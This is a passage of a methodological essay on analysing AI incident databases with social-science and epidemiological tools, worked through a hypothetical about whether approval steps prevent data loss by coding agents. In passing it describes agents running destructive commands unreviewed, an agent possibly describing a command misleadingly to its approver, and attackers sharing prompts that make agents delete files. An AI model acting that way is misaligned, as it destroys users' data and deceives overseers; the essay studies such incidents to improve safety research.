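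In *Replication Data for*, a reassessment of the dispute, Hollenbach and Pierskalla describe several sensitivity analyses they ran. They found no strong evidence that their result was "wholly an artifact of reporting bias". This is compatible with Weidmann's conclusion that the African pattern was consistent with reporting bias driving much of the effect. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence* challenges Weidmann more directly. It found that access to communication technology improved reporting of African violence from 2008 to 2010 only very slightly, but it measured how precisely reports dated each event. An unreported attack has no date to assess, so access could have a small effect on precision and a larger one on whether an attack enters the data at all.

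The safety team could apply Weidmann's test to its 132 recorded losses. Suppose 60 of the 96 losses without approval were minor and 36 severe, while 12 of the 36 losses with approval were minor and 24 severe. Each group has 144 harmless failures for comparison, so the odds ratio is 5 for minor losses and 1.5 for severe ones. That drop would strongly suggest selective recording but wouldn't prove it, because approval might really protect better against small mistakes than large ones, and severe losses are usually too few for a precise estimate.

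Comparing two sources can also reveal errors in existing records. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann describes a companion study that matched media accounts with incidents logged by American and Coalition forces in 2008 and 2009.

### Counting uses

When a database omits successes, an analyst can use a denominator, such as the number of sessions or miles, to compare failures per use instead of shares of failures.

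Automated driving has some of the best figures. American regulators require companies to report crashes that meet certain criteria, such as an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. From these reports, Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The incident rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of incidents nearly doubled.

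The mileage for 2025 is less certain than the number of crashes. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from totals published by the robotaxi company Waymo, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 incidents per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall doesn't depend on which estimate is used.

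General-purpose AI has no standard unit of use comparable to the mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, uses an index of usage as a rough substitute and divides an index of incidents by it. The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio fell by more than 80% over the period.

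Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two of the series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so one odd source is unlikely to have produced the result. But the ratio would also fall if a shrinking share of failures became public. Trout and colleagues suspect this is happening in the AI Incident Database, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. One comparison used OpenAI's figures for both parts of the ratio. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so that ratio fell by only an eighth. Better detection by OpenAI may have limited the fall. Trout and colleagues call their evidence directional, which seems right.

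For the approval example, the team would need the number of sessions run with and without approval. The vendor may have this, but outsiders almost certainly don't. Even a perfect count would not correct for unrecorded failures. If teams ran equal numbers of sessions of each kind, the recorded losses would still be 96 and 36, and the rate without approval would look 2.67 times as high even though the true rates were equal. Dividing by sessions removes harmless failures from the calculation, so the bias now depends only on s₁₁ / s₀₁, which in this example is also 2.67.

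For deliberate attacks, even the right denominator may be impossible to know. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or in deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

### Comparing failures with uneventful uses

A case-control study needs only a sample of successful uses. Epidemiologists developed the design to study rare diseases. They start with people who have the disease (the cases), choose comparable people who don't (the controls), and count how many in each group had the suspected exposure. The design deliberately over-represents the disease, but the odds ratio remains correct if exposure doesn't affect anyone's chance of selection. In the formula, s₁₁ then equals s₀₁ and s₁₀ equals s₀₀, so the selection factor is 1.

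The safety team could treat its 132 recorded losses as cases, 96 of which (73%) had no approval step. The team would then sample uneventful sessions from the same period, with similar tasks and access to live systems. If 73% of those sessions also had no approval step, there would be no association between losses and the lack of one. If only half had none, the odds ratio would be 2.67.

Finding suitable controls is hard. A vendor could draw them from its own session logs. An outsider might look for approval settings in public code repositories, but people who publish their settings may work differently from companies that run agents on private systems. The cases must be chosen just as carefully. If the press reported 60% of losses without approval and 22.5% of losses with it, even a perfect sample of controls would not correct the error. The team would do better to take every loss from the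 vendor's support records, whether or not the press reported it.

An influential study of automated vehicles illustrates how much the results depend on the controls. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles (1,099 with advanced self-driving systems and 1,001 with driver assistance) with about 35,100 involving human-driven ones. After matching, the odds ratio for advanced self-driving systems was 5.25 at dawn or dusk and 1.98 when turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding concluded that these vehicles had accidents that many times more often than human drivers in those conditions. The odds ratio for rain was 0.34, which they read as a lower likelihood of an accident.

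But the cases and controls in this comparison are all accidents, with no crash-free trips, so the odds ratios describe how the mix of accidents differs between vehicles and can't by themselves show how risky either is. Suppose both kinds of vehicle drive the same mix of hours and have one crash per million miles at dusk. In daylight, automated vehicles have one crash per million miles and human drivers have four. The odds ratio for dusk is then 4, even though the two are equally safe at dusk, because automated vehicles are safer in daylight. The ratio would also rise if automated vehicles did a larger share of their driving at dusk.

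The dusk result also depends on the adjustments. In the unmatched data, 3.5% of accidents involving automated vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of accidents involving human drivers, a difference in the opposite direction. The 3.5% includes driver-assistance accidents, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a fivefold difference that isn't visible in the raw figures is reason for caution. In the supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding describe accident frequency per distance travelled as crucial to the study. A comparison with crash-free miles from the same roads and hours would address the question their main analysis leaves open.

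A change of rules can also create a comparison group. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests comparing jurisdictions that will require human oversight earlier with those that will require it later. A vendor could similarly require approval for some customers from June and for the rest from December. Comparing how losses changed in the two groups over the summer would remove the effect of any fixed differences between them, such as in access to live systems. The comparison would still mislead if customers became less willing to report a loss once one of their own engineers had approved the action that caused it.

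### Putting limits on what is missing

If the team can't observe the unrecorded failures, it can calculate the most they could change the result. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, which require no assumption about what the missing cases look like.

Suppose the team knows that each group had 1,600 failures. In the group without approval, the database records 240 failures, including 96 that destroyed data, and omits the other 1,360. If none of the omitted failures destroyed data, the true share of failures that did is 6%. If all of them did, it is 91%. The same calculation for the approval group gives a range from about 2% to 91%. Having no approval step could therefore lower the share by as much as 85 percentage points or raise it by as much as 89.

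Such bounds are useful only when few cases are missing. With recorded shares of 40% and 20%, the team could be sure that losses were more common without approval only if fewer than one in six failures in each group had gone unrecorded. No public AI incident database is likely to be that complete, except perhaps for a narrow class of events that companies must report.

Narrower bounds require assumptions about which failures are recorded. The team might assume that a loss without approval is at most 1.5 times as likely to enter the database as a loss with approval, and that harmless failures are equally likely to enter with or without approval. The true odds ratio would then be at least 1.8, before allowing for chance. If the team states the 1.5 figure, readers who find it too optimistic can substitute their own.

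*Quantifying Automation Risk* also recommends the E-value, which measures how strong an unmeasured third factor would have to be to explain an association. The formula for a risk ratio RR is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). The recorded shares of 40% and 20% give a risk ratio of 2 and an E-value of about 3.4. Open access to live systems could explain the whole ratio if it were 3.4 times as common among agents without approval and also multiplied the risk of loss by 3.4. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Both are large, but teams that skip approval could easily differ that much in the access they allow. The E-value also takes the recorded risk ratio as given, so a high E-value does not rule out bias from selective recording.

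### Estimating the missing failures from overlap

Two databases that collect failures independently can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists count fish this way, marking and releasing some, then checking what proportion of a later catch is marked. *No News Is Good News* (2015), an article in *International Interactions*, applied the method to event data in which some events go unreported.

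If one source records n₁ events, another records n₂, and m events appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose a cyber insurer's claims include 80 losses caused by agents without approval, and 48 of them appear among the 96 such losses in the safety team's database. The estimated total is 96 × 80 / 48, or 160. The insurer also has 40 losses with approval, of which 9 appear among the team's 36, and the estimate is again 160. The team's database contains 60% of the insurer's losses without approval and 22.5% of those with it, which gives the recording probabilities. The method would expose the false pattern in this case, but to correct the odds ratio completely, the team would need similar figures for harmless failures, and insurers rarely receive claims for those.

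The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make an event more likely to appear in the other. Public AI incident databases violate that assumption because they draw on much of the same news coverage. Suppose the second source were another news-based database of the same size, and the overlaps were 72 and 27. The estimates would fall to about 107 losses without approval and 53 with it. Both would be too low, and the check would seem to confirm a difference that doesn't exist. Matching entries is also difficult when one database splits an event that the other treats as a single incident, and every missed match raises the estimated total.

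A useful second source therefore has to collect failures in some other way, for example through insurance claims, a vendor's support tickets, or the reports that manufacturers must file when they recall a medical device. Near-miss logs would help most with failures that approval steps stopped, which news reports rarely cover. *Quantifying Automation Risk* cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example. It also notes that most AI incident taxonomies, including the AI Incident Database's, have no field for a system's level of automation. A team that obtained a second source would therefore probably have to code approval in both sources.

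## Allowing for incidents that share a model, a product or a developer

Even a complete list of failures could exaggerate the evidence for the safety team's claim, because many of the 420 failures may have a common cause. The usual confidence interval treats failures as independent, meaning that once the analyst knows whether an agent had an approval step, the outcome of one failure gives no information about the outcome of another. AI incidents often don't meet this condition.

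Many products run on the same model, so one weakness can cause failures in all of them. A single faulty release can delete data for dozens of customers in an afternoon. One incident can also lead to others, as when an attacker publishes a prompt that makes an agent delete files and other people reuse it. An incident can also make later losses less likely, as when the vendor blocks the command that did the damage.

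Paeth and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database has multiple entries for crashes involving the same vehicle models and driving systems. One car may have braked unexpectedly on a highway while another misidentified a stop sign, but the reports often lack the technical detail needed to tell such failures apart.

### One incident or many

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) use facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints to illustrate the counting problem. If someone reported every misidentification of a Palestinian, recording each as a separate incident would show the scale of the harm, but the work would soon overwhelm the editors and leave them little time to examine any incident in depth.

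Their solution was the "variant". In the database's current guide, Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Each further misidentification at the checkpoint would be a variant of the first. McGregor and colleagues proposed numbering variants under the original incident, so that AIID:100.3 would identify variant 3 of incident 100. When they announced the change, they also hoped that variants would build up large collections of inputs that had led to harm, for developers to use in safety testing.

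The rule lets editors give a repeated failure its own incident ID if treating it as a variant would obscure a distinct actor, location or institutional response. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to count repeated failures, or harm from one model across many separate deployments. Researchers also use the word "variant" loosely. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) defines a variant in much the usual way, but its test set of "475 variants" is an eighth of its 3,805 reports, so the word seems to mean reports there.

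Whether variants are counted separately can change the result of a cross-case test. Suppose one faulty release of a product that lacked an approval step caused 30 of the safety team's 96 losses. If the database listed them as one incident with 29 variants, and the team counted only incidents, the 96 losses would become 67 and the odds ratio would fall from 2.67 to 1.86. The larger count is better for measuring harm, because 30 customers lost data. But as evidence that a missing approval step leads to data loss, the 30 losses are worth little more than one, because a single bug caused them all.

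The team can keep both kinds of information by giving each event its own row and adding columns for the product, release, model and developer. It can then allow for connections between events in its statistics.

### The design effect

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics, instead of individual patients, to a treatment. Patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so a hundred patients from one clinic provide less information than a hundred from different clinics. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard correction, known as the design effect:

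design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here, m is the number of incidents in each cluster and r is the correlation between incidents in the same cluster. Rutterford and colleagues interpret r as the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between clusters. r is 0 when incidents in the same cluster are no more alike than incidents in different ones, and 1 when every incident in a cluster has the same outcome. Dividing the number of incidents by the design effect gives the number of independent incidents that would carry the same information.

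Suppose the 420 failures come from 20 products, an average of 21 each, and r is 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.15, or 4, so the 420 failures carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The odds ratio is still 2.67. The standard error of its logarithm grows with the square root of the design effect, so the standard error doubles from 0.23 to 0.46, and the 95% interval widens from 1.7–4.2 to about 1.1–6.5.

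| Correlation within a product (r) | Design effect | Equivalent independent failures | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 420 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 210 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 105 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 60 | 0.8 to 8.7 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 0.3 to 21 |

The interval includes 1 once r exceeds about 0.19. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, but AI products may not behave like groups of students. An estimate of r from the team's own 20 products would be very uncertain, so the team should report results for a range of values of r.

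The formula assumes that clusters are the same size. That is nearly true here if 12 products without approval have 20 failures each and 8 products with approval have 22 or 23 each. Real products vary much more. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke treatment, uses a version by Kerry and Bland that allows for this:

design effect = 1 + r × ((cv² + 1) × m − 1)

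Here m is the average cluster size, and cv is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by that average. If one popular product accounted for 27% of the failures and the other 19 shared the rest equally, cv would be about 1. The design effect would then be about 7, and the interval would run from about 0.8 to 8.8.

The example also assumes that each product has a single approval setting. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that the correction depends on how strongly both the suspected cause and the outcome cluster. If customers chose their own settings, and about the same share of each product's failures had no approval step, clustering would hardly widen the interval. The team could then also compare failures with and without approval within the same product, which would remove fixed differences between products.

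MacKinnon and colleagues warn that intervals for clustered data can be unreliable in finite samples. With 20 products, a more conservative interval based on the t-distribution is about 1.0 to 7.0.

The team must also decide what counts as a cluster. Suppose the 20 products run on only five models, with four products per model, and products on the same model share an approval setting. Failures in different products on the same model have a correlation of 0.03, which is too small to notice between any two products. Each failure is now correlated with about 20 others in its own product and, more weakly, with 63 in other products. The design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.15 + 63 × 0.03, or about 5.9, and the interval runs from about 0.9 to 7.9, so the result is inconclusive.

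### Geo-nested analysis

The design effect allows for dependence but doesn't explain it. In *Geo-Nested Analysis*, Harbers and Ingram (2017) use case studies to find out where the dependence comes from. They point out that the cross-case test in Lieberman's design assumes independent units, although protests, policies and violence often spread from one place to another. If a case study traces an outcome to events in a neighbouring county, it casts doubt on a regression that treats counties as independent.

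Their method starts with an ordinary regression that ignores location. The researcher then builds a connectivity matrix, W, which records whether and how strongly each pair of units is connected. Most researchers base W on geographic proximity. Moran's I, a measure of similarity between connected units, shows whether the regression's errors cluster. A positive value means that if the regression underestimates violence in one county, it tends to do so in neighbouring counties too.

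Lagrange multiplier tests help distinguish two patterns. In a "spatial lag", an outcome in one place affects the same outcome nearby, as when a killing leads to revenge in the next county. In a "spatial error" pattern, neighbouring places share a cause that the regression omits. When both patterns are present, the tests indicate which is more prominent.

If the diagnosis is a lag, the researcher looks for the process that carries the outcome from one place to another, which Harbers and Ingram call a vector of transmission. She chooses places where the estimated influence of neighbours is especially strong, and might compare them with places where it is absent. If the diagnosis is spatial error, she looks for the missing cause in places where the errors cluster most strongly. In both situations she studies a place together with its neighbours. If there is spatial error but she only wants to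 test the original explanation, she can choose a well-predicted place with no significant local clustering and study it without its neighbours.

Harbers and Ingram demonstrate the method on homicide rates in 3,085 American counties in 1990, using data from a study by Baller and colleagues. The regression included deprivation, population structure, age, divorce and unemployment. In the South, homicide rates followed a spatial lag pattern, in which a rate one point higher in neighbouring counties went with a local rate about 0.3 points higher. In the rest of the country, they followed a spatial error pattern, which suggests that the regression had omitted causes that neighbouring counties shared.

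They then estimated how these patterns varied locally. The five counties with the strongest positive lag were all in West Virginia. Some counties in southern Florida had a negative lag, meaning that more violence nearby went with less violence locally. Outside the South, the strongest positive error clustering was in four Wisconsin counties, including Milwaukee, and in Lake County, Illinois. These are suggestions about where to do case studies, and Harbers and Ingram do not report having done any there. Some local estimates look too large to take literally. The highest lag, 1.11, would mean that a county's homicide rate responded more than one for one to its neighbours' average.

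Another of their examples is a study of lynchings in the American South from 1890 to 1919, which found that mob violence in nearby counties made a lynching less likely. The study suggested that news of the violence had already intimidated Black residents, and it used distance as a proxy for the spread of news. A case study using archives might reveal whether people heard the news by word of mouth or read it in newspapers. A researcher could then replace distance in W with road links or newspaper circulation and run the analysis again.

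### Connecting incidents without a map

For AI incidents, a shared model can replace geographic proximity. The team could enter 1 in W for each pair of failures involving the same model and 0 for every other pair, with separate matrices for shared products and developers. Harbers and Ingram recommend their approach for networks as well as maps. If W connects only failures in the same product, and each product has the same number of failures, Moran's I calculated from the regression's errors estimates r in the design effect.

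*Spatial Tools for Case Selection* (Ingram and Harbers, 2020) describes the choice of W as a theory of how units influence each other. Connecting failures by model makes sense if the team suspects a common technical weakness. For copied attacks, W should link each failure only to later ones in which people used the same prompt. For fixes, W should link an incident to later failures of the product that the vendor changed.

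The team can also use these links to decide what to study. If three products on one model all lose data more often than expected from their approval settings, the team should examine them together for a shared flaw, such as a tendency to run risky clean-up commands. If it suspects that one attacker copied another, it should check whether the later attacker could have seen the earlier attack. If losses fell after a fix, it should check whether the fix had reached the customers whose agents later failed without losing data. Ingram and Harbers also recommend studying outliers. A product that rarely loses data may have an effective safeguard if other products on the same model often lose data.

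Influence is harder to distinguish from a common cause when cases are linked by a shared model than when they are linked by geography. County A may border B, and B may border C, without A bordering C, so a researcher can see whether an effect fades as it spreads. Products built on the same model are all neighbours of one another and may have no neighbours outside the group. Similar failures could reflect either a flaw in the model or attackers copying each other, and the Lagrange multiplier tests have little information with which to distinguish the two. The order of events can help, because copying takes time and requires someone to know about the earlier attack. But this requires accurate dates, and databases often have only the date of the first news report.

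### When the model is undisclosed

Companies often don't disclose which model their product uses, whereas a county's location is public. MacKinnon and colleagues' methods require the analyst to know which observations belong to which cluster, and to have good reason to think that the clusters are independent. If the five models in the earlier example were secret, the team would probably treat the 20 products as unrelated and report an interval of 1.1 to 6.5 when it should report 0.9 to 7.9. Similarly, if the software reads a blank entry in W as 0, the analysis treats two failures as unrelated when nobody knows whether they are.

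Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database not to infer an undisclosed developer from a system's style or from market share. If the system behind either of two similar events is unknown, they usually prefer to link the events as related incidents instead of calling one a variant. This protects companies from false accusations, but it means that two failures may not be independent even if neither is labeled a variant of the other.

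Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, so even when reports disclose the name, failures from 2022 and 2026 may have little else in common. The team should record the version if it can, or at least the date, and check whether the result changes when it splits a long-lived product's incidents into several clusters.

When some products' models are undisclosed, the team can run the analysis twice, once treating each of those products as having its own model and once treating them all as sharing one. If the interval excludes 1 both times, the missing names probably don't matter much. The team can also group products by developer, but this fails when several companies license the same model from a supplier.

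Case studies can recover some of the missing links. A court filing or a vendor's report on an outage may name the model, and the team can then correct W and repeat the cross-case test. If several products start failing in the same way within a few days, the team has reason to ask their vendors about a shared model update, although copied attacks or copied news reports could produce the same pattern.

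## Choosing which incidents to study closely

The safety team can't investigate all 420 failures in depth. It might manage a dozen, and what it learns will depend heavily on which ones it chooses. Lieberman's rules for choosing cases depend on whether the researcher is testing a model or building a new one.

### Lieberman's rules

The researcher tests a model by studying on-the-line cases, which the model predicts well. Something unusual has already happened in a badly predicted case, so failing to find the expected process there would be weak evidence against the theory.

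The cases should also differ widely on the suspected cause. Fearon and Laitin (2013), in *Integrating Qualitative and Quantitative Methods*, argue that poverty makes civil war more likely because poor states have weak armies and police. If they are right, police in rich countries should also have found and crushed small rebel groups early. A researcher who studied only poor countries would never check this.

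To build a new model, the researcher includes at least one off-the-line case, meaning an incident whose outcome the existing model predicted poorly, because a cause missing from that model may explain the outcome.

Lieberman allows researchers to choose cases at random only when they are testing a model. Any on-the-line case should work for testing, and random selection prevents researchers from favouring cases that suit them. Building a model requires particular kinds of case, which a few random draws could easily miss.

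Researchers also shouldn't test a theory on the cases that suggested it. If the safety team first thought of approval steps after reading about the OpenClaw agent that tried to delete Summer Yue's emails, it can't count that incident as a successful test.

This last rule is disputed. Bennett, Braumoeller and Severini (2026), in *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road*, follow the methodologists Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman in arguing that evidence from a case has the same force whether the theory came before or after it. That seems right when the evidence, such as a log entry, is used to explain a single incident. But an incident that caught the team's attention because it fitted the theory well is a poor guide to how often the theory holds. Bennett and colleagues themselves recommend leaving such cases out when testing a new variable statistically.

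### What different kinds of case can reveal

*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes a wider range of options, using a regression of democracy on national income in 1995. Twenty-six countries were typical, scoring within one point of the prediction on a 21-point democracy scale. Eight were strongly deviant, including Singapore and Cuba, which scored more than ten points below the prediction. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were extreme cases because they had the lowest possible democracy scores. Nepal was the most influential case, meaning that dropping it would have changed the regression most.

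Typical cases are useful for checking a mechanism. Deviant cases may reveal a missing cause, but Bennett and colleagues point out that they may also result from chance, measurement error or a cause unique to that case. Influential cases are worth checking because a mistake in one could distort the result. In the approval example, no single incident has much influence. Removing one loss without an approval step lowers the odds ratio only from 2.67 to 2.64. Counting the 30 losses from a single faulty release as one incident lowered it to 1.86, so the team should look for influential releases and products instead.

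In a pathway case, the suspected cause probably produced the outcome, because the other known causes made that outcome unlikely. One way to choose such a case is to find the one whose outcome the model predicts much better once the researcher adds the suspected cause, compared with the improvement for other cases. For the safety team, a good candidate would be an incident in which an agent ran without approval and destroyed data even though it had little access and a simple task.

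The methodologist Jason Seawright has since argued for studying deviant and extreme cases over typical ones. To find a confounder, a third factor that affects both cause and outcome, Seawright recommends cases with extreme values of the suspected cause. A confounder shifts the cause and the outcome together, so it doesn't move a case away from the regression line, and badly predicted cases are no more likely than others to reveal it. In incident research, this would mean studying the most autonomous agents and asking what else their owners had done differently.

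Seawright also recommends deviant cases for tracing a mechanism that the researcher already suspects. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, explains why this can work. A case's distance from the regression line reflects both unrelated influences on the outcome and how strongly the cause acts in that case. For example, extra schooling might do little for a country's growth because it undermines a productive tradition of craftwork, but the country would still sit on the line if good leadership raised growth by about the amount lost.

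Hertog therefore prefers "reinforcing" outliers, in which the outcome is stronger than the model predicts. In a simulation that gave the two components equal weight, about 13% of cases just below the line had lost so much of the cause's effect that the same loss would remove almost half of the effect even where the cause was strongest. Under 2% of cases moderately above the line had lost that much. If a mechanism is absent from a reinforcing outlier, it probably isn't common elsewhere.

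The advice applies to testing a mechanism specified in advance. Someone exploring without a hypothesis could mistake whatever made the outlier unusual for part of the general process. The exact percentages also depend on Hertog's assumptions, since nobody can observe how much a cause's strength varies between real cases.

### Random selection

Fearon and Laitin object to letting researchers choose their cases at all. Most researchers choose cases that illustrate their argument well, and even the suspicion of cherry-picking weakens a reader's confidence. Calling a case "hard" for the theory doesn't help much, because Fearon and Laitin know of no published work that announced a hard case and then reported that the theory had failed it. For their own research on civil war, they drew 25 countries at random within groups defined by region and by whether the country had had a civil war, then wrote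 a history of each.

However, a small random sample can be badly unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring simulated a variable running from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5. The sample average was typically off by about 0.01 in samples of 1,000 cases and by about 0.13 in samples of five. Drawing cases at random within groups reduces this problem because the researcher fixes how many come from each group.

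The safety team should choose its cases at random, because it has hundreds of incidents that look alike in the database and a stake in the answer. This would depart from common practice. *Building on Solid Ground* (Rohlfing and Starke, 2013) reviewed a set of published studies that combined regression with case studies and found that none had chosen its cases at random.

### When the labels are wrong

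All of these rules except purely random choice use the statistical model to sort the cases. Rohlfing (2008) argues in *What You See and What You Get* that this can make a nested analysis worse than using either method alone. If the model omits an important cause, a case may look typical when it isn't, and the researcher will study the wrong cases while believing she has sound statistical grounds for choosing them.

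Suppose that open access to live systems explains the whole gap in the approval example, and that the database doesn't record access. The full figures would look like this:

| Agent's access to live systems | Data destroyed, no approval step | Data destroyed, approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 88 of 160 failures (55%) | 22 of 40 failures (55%) |
| Limited | 8 of 80 failures (10%) | 14 of 140 failures (10%) |
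| All | 96 of 240 failures (40%) | 36 of 180 failures (20%) |

Approval makes no difference in either of the first two rows. The team sees only the last row, so it predicts a 20% chance of loss with an approval step and finds such a loss fairly surprising. For the 22 such losses with open access, the correct figure is 55%, so they need no explanation. The eight losses without approval under limited access should puzzle the team, but it can't tell them apart from the other 88 losses without approval.

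If the team picks a loss without approval to illustrate its theory, it will almost certainly pick one with open access. It will find an agent that ran a destructive command without asking anyone, and may conclude that the case study confirms the regression. Only testing whether an engineer would have refused the command could expose the error. Someone who had never seen the regression might have started by asking why the agent could reach the data.

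Bennett and colleagues take two precautions from Rohlfing's article. The researcher should work backwards from the outcome to its possible causes as well as forwards from the suspected cause, which may reveal omitted causes. She can also do some case studies before the statistics, to learn what the dataset should include. Reading a dozen incident reports might be enough to show the safety team that it needs a column for access. Researchers mostly begin with the regression instead, and Rohlfing suggests elsewhere that this is because they think case studies are worth doing only once there is a cross-case pattern to explain.

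If a case study suggests a new variable, adding it to the model may move the deviant case onto the fitted line. Additional variables tend to improve the fit even when no causal mechanism lies behind them, so the new variable needs evidence from other cases.

Rohlfing and Starke later worked out a procedure for researchers who can't settle on a single model. The researchers use theory to list every defensible model, then use standard diagnostics to discard as many as possible. They label each case under every remaining model and study only the cases whose label stays the same. A case counts as typical if its outcome falls inside the model's prediction interval, the range that should contain a given proportion of outcomes, such as 90%, if the model is correct.

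They tried this on data about whether political parties in 25 democracies shift left or right in response to their rivals. Two models gave nearly identical estimates and fitted equally well, but 19 cases changed label between them, compared with 131 that were deviant under both. The most typical case and the most deviant case also differed between the models, so the common advice to study the best-predicted case would have led to different cases depending on an arbitrary choice of model.

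The procedure can't help when every model omits the same variable, which is the more likely problem with incident databases. If no database records an agent's access, the labels will be wrong even though they agree across all the models.

Another reply is that a nested analysis doesn't need to start with a correct model. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Daniel Galvin and Seawright, who assume the first regression is full of errors and use case studies to find and partly correct them. This answers Rohlfing well when researchers are building a model, but less well when they are testing one, because a researcher who expects confirmation may stop once she finds the process she was looking for.

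### Choosing by cell when the outcome is yes or no

Lieberman's distinction doesn't work at all in the approval example. The model assigns a 40% chance of data loss to every failure without approval and a 20% chance to every failure with approval. Each failure either causes data loss or doesn't, so the actual outcome is always 100% or 0% and no incident falls on the line. A prediction interval doesn't help, because both outcomes are well within what the model allows. As Bennett and colleagues note, even an event with a predicted chance of 90% should fail to happen one time in ten.

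Ranking incidents by their distance from the prediction would be misleading. The closest incidents are harmless failures with approval, which are 20 points away. Losses without approval, which the team's claim is about, are 60 points away, the third closest of the four types. The team would do better to ignore the distances and choose incidents from each cell of the original table.

| Cell | Recorded failures | Distance from prediction | What a case can test |
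|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step, data destroyed | 96 | 60 points | Whether a reviewer would have seen the danger and refused the command |
| No approval step, data not destroyed | 144 | 40 points | What prevented a loss, such as limited access, a backup or a harmless task |
| Approval step, data destroyed | 36 | 80 points | Why approval failed, or whether someone had switched it off |
| Approval step, data not destroyed | 144 | 20 points | Whether a reviewer stopped anything dangerous |

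Losses without approval are the most direct test. Fearon and Laitin argue more generally that if a theory links a cause to an outcome through particular steps, cases with both the cause and the outcome tell us the most about whether those steps occurred. These losses are also what Hertog calls reinforcing outliers, because the outcome is worse than the 40% prediction.

A single loss is not enough to test the claim, though. Even if the entire gap is causal, an approval step would have prevented only about 48 of the 96 losses, so a loss drawn at random has an even chance of being one that would have happened anyway. If the team drew five at random and found that approval would have prevented none of them, the claim would be doubtful, because that result would have about a 3% chance of occurring if the claim were true.

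Incidents in which data was lost even though approval was required can show where the claim does not hold. In some, the engineer may have approved a deletion without reading it. In others, the agent may have described the command misleadingly, and only a better-designed approval step would have helped. If approval turns out to have been switched off in many of these incidents, the coding is wrong and the team must correct the table before doing anything else.

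Harmless failures with approval are the only incidents in the table where approval could have worked, but they are easy to overlook because nothing about them seems to need explaining. If the team reads incidents from this cell and finds none in which engineers refused a dangerous command, something else probably limited the losses.

Some questions need more than four cells. If the team suspects that approval matters only for agents with open access, Bennett and colleagues' advice on interactions implies that the team needs cases with each combination of approval and access. If it studied only agents with open access and no approval, it could not tell whether these two conditions cause damage in combination or each on its own. According to Bennett and colleagues, Fairfield and Charman would start from the cases that best discriminate between rival explanations. Here those are agents with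 approval and open access, whose logs should record whether engineers refused destructive commands or let them through.

When a cell contains few cases, the team can study all of them instead of sampling. Fearon and Laitin recount how the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, who theorised that democratising states start wars, examined all ten countries in their data that were democratising when they started one. Once the safety team knew about access, it could likewise study all eight losses that occurred without approval under limited access.

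A nested analysis could also pair cases. A "most similar" comparison would match a loss where no approval was required with a harmless failure where it was, keeping the task, AI model and access the same. Hertog found in simulations that pairs with contrasting causes were much less likely than single cases to lead researchers to miss a real effect, especially when the pair's outcomes differed by more than the statistical model predicted. This comparison suits the claim about approval because researchers can look for an unreviewed command in the loss and a refusal in the harmless failure.

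### Incidents without harm

Two of the four cells contain failures in which no data were lost. Political scientists call these negative cases, and they are hard to choose among because there are so many. Most countries, for example, have no revolution in most years. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes studying only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. A case qualifies if at least one cause in the theory made the outcome more likely and no known condition made it impossible.

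A coding agent with read-only access can't delete anything, so when one fails without data loss, an approval step isn't the reason. Including these failures in the dataset can waste a case study and distort the cross-case test. Suppose read-only agents account for 84 of the 144 harmless failures with an approval step and 24 of the 144 without one. Removing them leaves 60 and 120 harmless failures, and the odds ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.33.

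The principle is hard to apply because possibility is usually a matter of degree. An agent with limited access may be able to delete one project's files but not the customer database. The team needs a fixed rule, such as requiring that the agent had permission to delete or overwrite data that somebody needed. It should apply the rule to the agent's settings without knowing whether there was an approval step. Otherwise it could change the odds ratio substantially by deciding doubtful cases in favour of its hypothesis.

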